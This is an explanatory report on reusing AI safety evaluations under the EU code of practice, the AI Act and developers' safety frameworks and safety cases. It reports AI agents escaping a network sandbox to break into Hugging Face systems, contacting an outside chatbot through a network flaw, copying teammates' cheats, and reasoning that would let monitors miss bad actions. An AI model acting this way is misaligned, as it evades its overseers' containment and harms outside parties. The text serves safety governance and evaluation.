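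A second AI system that reads the agent's reasoning may not be enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite another incident involving Mythos 5, in which Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Network controls don't depend on how the agent justifies its actions. iTnews reports that AISI is building finer-grained network controls and real-time monitoring into its future tests. An agent that wrongly decides a stranger's project is part of the exercise should then be unable to reach it.

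## Rules and safety cases that reuse evaluations of general AI models

A firm that deploys an AI agent usually relies on tests run by the model's developer. Developers also want to reuse tests of their earlier models, since a new model may differ little from one already on sale. The European Union has set formal conditions for this second kind of reuse.

### When an earlier model can stand in for a new one

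The conditions are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The code's drafters assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. This part requires them to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

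When a provider, the company that puts a model on the market, reassesses a model, it can reuse any parts of that model's previous assessments that are still appropriate. It can also argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than another, called the safe reference model, and so avoid some of the usual duties.

A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk on three conditions:

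1. It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The chapter presumes this for the provider's own models, and for any other model that the provider has enough information to assess fully, including its parameters.
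3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
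3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The provider must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe, it can rely on that assessment for Sonnet if Sonnet has similar safety measures. Suppose that Opus, the most capable of the three, scores 60 on a cyberattack benchmark and 60 on a biology benchmark, while Sonnet scores 45 and 66. The company could rely on the Opus assessment for cyberattack risk, but it would need to assess Sonnet's biological risk separately unless it could show that the six extra points made no material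 difference.

Each comparison applies to a single version of a model, and the chapter counts the same model with access to different tools as a different version. Giving a model a new tool can therefore require a new comparison, even without retraining.

The main benefit to the provider is less outside scrutiny. It does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report. If the comparison holds for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates that the chapter requires for the most capable models. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. The provider makes the judgement itself, and the conditions do not include the office's approval.

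To use the exemption, a provider must compare benchmark scores for capability, but for the model's tendencies it only has to be unaware of any difference that would raise the risk. A provider that has tested those tendencies less will know of fewer differences. Future of Life Institute (2025) overstates the standard in a table comparing companies' outside testing, where it summarises the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

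The first condition also allows a model already on sale in July 2025 to serve as a reference model, even if it never went through the chapter's assessment. Such a model's time on the market is some evidence of safety, but only for the tools and tasks that people gave it.

Small increases could also add up. If each of ten successive models scored 2% higher than the one before, the last would score about 20% higher than the first. The chapter probably prevents this, because a newer reference model must have completed a full assessment, and a model whose assessment omitted some parts would be unlikely to qualify.

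If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers that it has a dangerous ability, the newer model's provider has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. Six months is a long time for a model already in use, although the provider must act sooner if it finds the newer model's risks unacceptable.

### When the tools or the use change

Under the safety chapter, a provider must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its safety justification. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each task, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other software. Other examples are serious incidents involving a similar model and evidence that the tests poorly predict how the model behaves outside testing.

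A provider that deliberately changes its model must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version, though it can keep the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For other changes, the provider should update the report within a reasonable time.

The provider must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. The Ariane 5 engineers had no such statement for their guidance software. Such a statement is more useful when its wording is specific, because an assumption of "ordinary business use" is too vague to check. If a provider writes that its justification assumes the model cannot send email, anyone adding an email tool can see that the assumption no longer holds.

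The tests must match the expected use, with equivalent tools and surrounding software. Providers have to consider integrations they are planning and those they know customers already use with similar models, but they may never hear about many others. They must monitor the model inside their own products, and for other companies' products they can use sources such as user feedback, incident reports and public forums.

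If the invoice firm connects its agent to a live bank account, that alone would hardly count as a material change in the model's use. A fraudulent £5,000 invoice is also far below the threshold for a systemic risk, which OpenAI defines as a scenario in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The developer could therefore be right that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the firm would still not know whether its agent pays fraudulent invoices.

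### Who has to assess the finished agent

The AI Act places some duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model and others on those who build or use a system with it. The European Commission says that Article 53 applies to all providers of these models, and that Article 55 adds duties for the few most advanced models. Article 53 requires a provider to document its model and give relevant information to companies that intend to build it into AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

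Under the Act, a system's provider is whoever puts the finished system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. One firm can be both. Most of their duties depend on whether the Act classes the use as high-risk, as it does for screening job applicants. The table compares screening applicants with paying invoices.

| | Agent that screens job applicants | Agent that pays invoices |
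|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | Documents the model and, if it is among the most advanced, assesses its systemic risks | The same |
| System's provider | Manages the system's risks and tests it for its intended purpose | No equivalent assessment |
| Deployer | Follows the instructions, assigns people to oversee the system and monitors it | No equivalent duties |

Some of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act does not require anyone to assess the finished installation of the invoice agent, whereas an integrator must assess a finished robot cell. The firm may have good documentation of the model, but it can decide whether to compare that documentation with its own accounts, permissions and staff.

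### How OpenAI uses results from one stage at the next

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

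During research, the model works in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, so before allowing such use, it again tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay recorded work sessions from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to see how the new model tends to behave.

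The replays reuse tasks but produce new results, much as a car developer reruns a scenario library on new software. The replayed tasks are probably closer to staff's real work than invented ones. But if the new model tries something nobody tried in the original session, the recording contains no response to it, and the testers have to supply one.

OpenAI also reuses evidence from internal deployment when it decides on a public release. It considers how the model behaved in staff's work and reviews monitoring alerts to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. This evidence supplements new tests. Before release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety evaluations, and it also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. The extra testing makes sense because some members of the public will try to make the model cause harm, and a lack of problems during employees' use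 is weak evidence of how it will respond to them.

OpenAI also publishes new results when it updates a model. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its system card for the October versions of two existing models, has sections on jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in material the models read, hallucinations, and whether the models obey restrictions and warnings.

Anthropic relied more heavily on an earlier result when it allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards. Developers who want to rely on the EU's exemption can use the section on similarly safe or safer models in METR's sample safety framework (2025) as a template.

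### Safety cases for training a model

Researchers proposed safety cases for advanced AI well before developers adopted the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but listed open questions about how to build them.

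In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

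The November document describes much of the evidence such a case could use. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits what a model can do, virtual machines, and a network boundary around the computing cluster. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. Monitors check everything the models produce, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

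An incident on 20 September shows why an assessor should look at the whole response, not just the 35 seconds. An agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work did not stop for another two and a half hours, and a faster switch would not have shortened the time people took to decide.

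A customer can reuse very little of a safety case for training, because a safety case applies only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI's training runs take place in a closed computing cluster with OpenAI's own monitors and staff. The invoice firm's agent has a bank account and an internet connection, and the firm may have nobody watching it at night.

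### Arguments from inability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause a particular harm, or because it could but does not tend to. The argument from inability should carry over to more settings. A model that cannot carry out a complex cyberattack still cannot when a customer rewrites its instructions or adds a dishonest teammate, but either change may affect how it tends to behave, as the agent experiments showed.

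The usual objection is that a test may miss an ability that better tools, better prompts or further training would reveal. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and an agent succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the attack in about one attempt in 1,000. A test with 100 attempts then has a 91% chance of recording no success. The table shows what could happen after the test without any change to the underlying model.

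| Conditions | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| One attempt, as tested | 0.1% |
| 1,000 independent attempts | 62% |
| One attempt, with tools that raise each step to 80% | 11% |
| One attempt, with tools that raise each step to 90% | 35% |

An evaluator who scored only complete attacks could easily conclude that the agent was incapable of one. Scoring each step separately would show that the agent was halfway to completing every step, and that result would not support an argument that the agent is unable to carry out an attack.

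The safety chapter addresses this problem by requiring providers to draw out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools and extra training. They must get at least as much out of the model as likely misusers could. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, and allow a margin for improvements after the assessment. These precautions strengthen the argument, but evaluators can only try techniques they know about.

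OpenAI first thought that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. "With the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test without those tools could have understated Astra's capabilities.

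The rating matters because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models rated "Critical", and before deployment for models rated "High", the next level down. A test that misses an ability may therefore lead the developer to leave out a safeguard. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a high risk. OpenAI has been preparing another version of the framework since August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

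Developers sometimes claim that a model cannot do something because of its environment rather than its own limits, and such a claim does not carry over to other environments. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on a network designed to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents communicated by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet through that service and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim that the agents could not get out was based on how OpenAI had set up its network, and it was false for that network.

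The same limit applies to OpenAI's continuing tests of its containment. If its strongest current models fail to break out, that is decent evidence that models of similar ability would also fail on that network. A more capable model might find a route that the others missed.

### Arguments from disposition

An argument from inability can carry over from a stronger model to a weaker one, as in the example of Opus and Sonnet, but an argument from disposition may not, because a weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved. In the experiments on cheating, gpt-4.1 copied a teammate's accepted cheat far more often than the newer gpt-5.6-terra did. The EU's treatment of tendencies therefore looks too lenient. A provider can use benchmarks to show that a smaller model is less capable, but it has little reason to presume that the model will be equally honest without testing its honesty too.

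Evidence about a model's disposition can still support some reuse. A model that behaves well under several unrelated temptations gives its next user better grounds for confidence than one that has passed the same kind of test many times. But while evaluators testing capability can add tools and computing time to look for the most a model can do, they have no similar way to find the worst instructions it might receive or the worst people and systems it might encounter. A developer relying on evidence about disposition therefore needs tests in settings like the customer's, or protections that would still work if the model misbehaved.

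### Cost and speed against testing each deployment

The case for reuse is strongest when a provider releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. Under the safety chapter, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and a public call for outside evaluators might stay open for another 20. If the evaluation starts only after the call closes, a smaller model could be ready eight weeks before its outside tests are finished. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the chapter allows for a provider failing to find any, and the evaluators' time is probably better spent on the most capable model.

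The drafters also wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to risk, and encouraged companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing methods is easier to defend than sharing conclusions, because each company still produces its own results.

Safety engineers who want a separate safety case for each deployment can cite their own definition of a safety case, which ties the conclusion to a context. They can also cite OpenAI, which tests a model again before moving it from its research environment to its own offices, even though it designed the model and employs the people who will use it there. A customer knows less about the model and may give it access to equally sensitive systems.

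Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides mean different tests. Evaluating biological weapons risk needs specialists and deep access to the model, so having every customer repeat it would be wasteful. The invoice firm needs a much smaller test. It could run the agent in a copy of its accounts on 200 past invoices and 20 fraudulent ones, and see which the agent pays. No developer can run this test without the firm's invoices, policies and approval rules.

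Firms with similar uses could share some of the cost of testing, as railways do with a safety case for a whole type of installation. An accounting software company might test an agent that pays known suppliers up to a fixed limit, and publish the agent's permissions and instructions. A firm that kept the same settings could rely on most of the test results. If it also let the agent change suppliers' bank details, it would have to test for fraud again.
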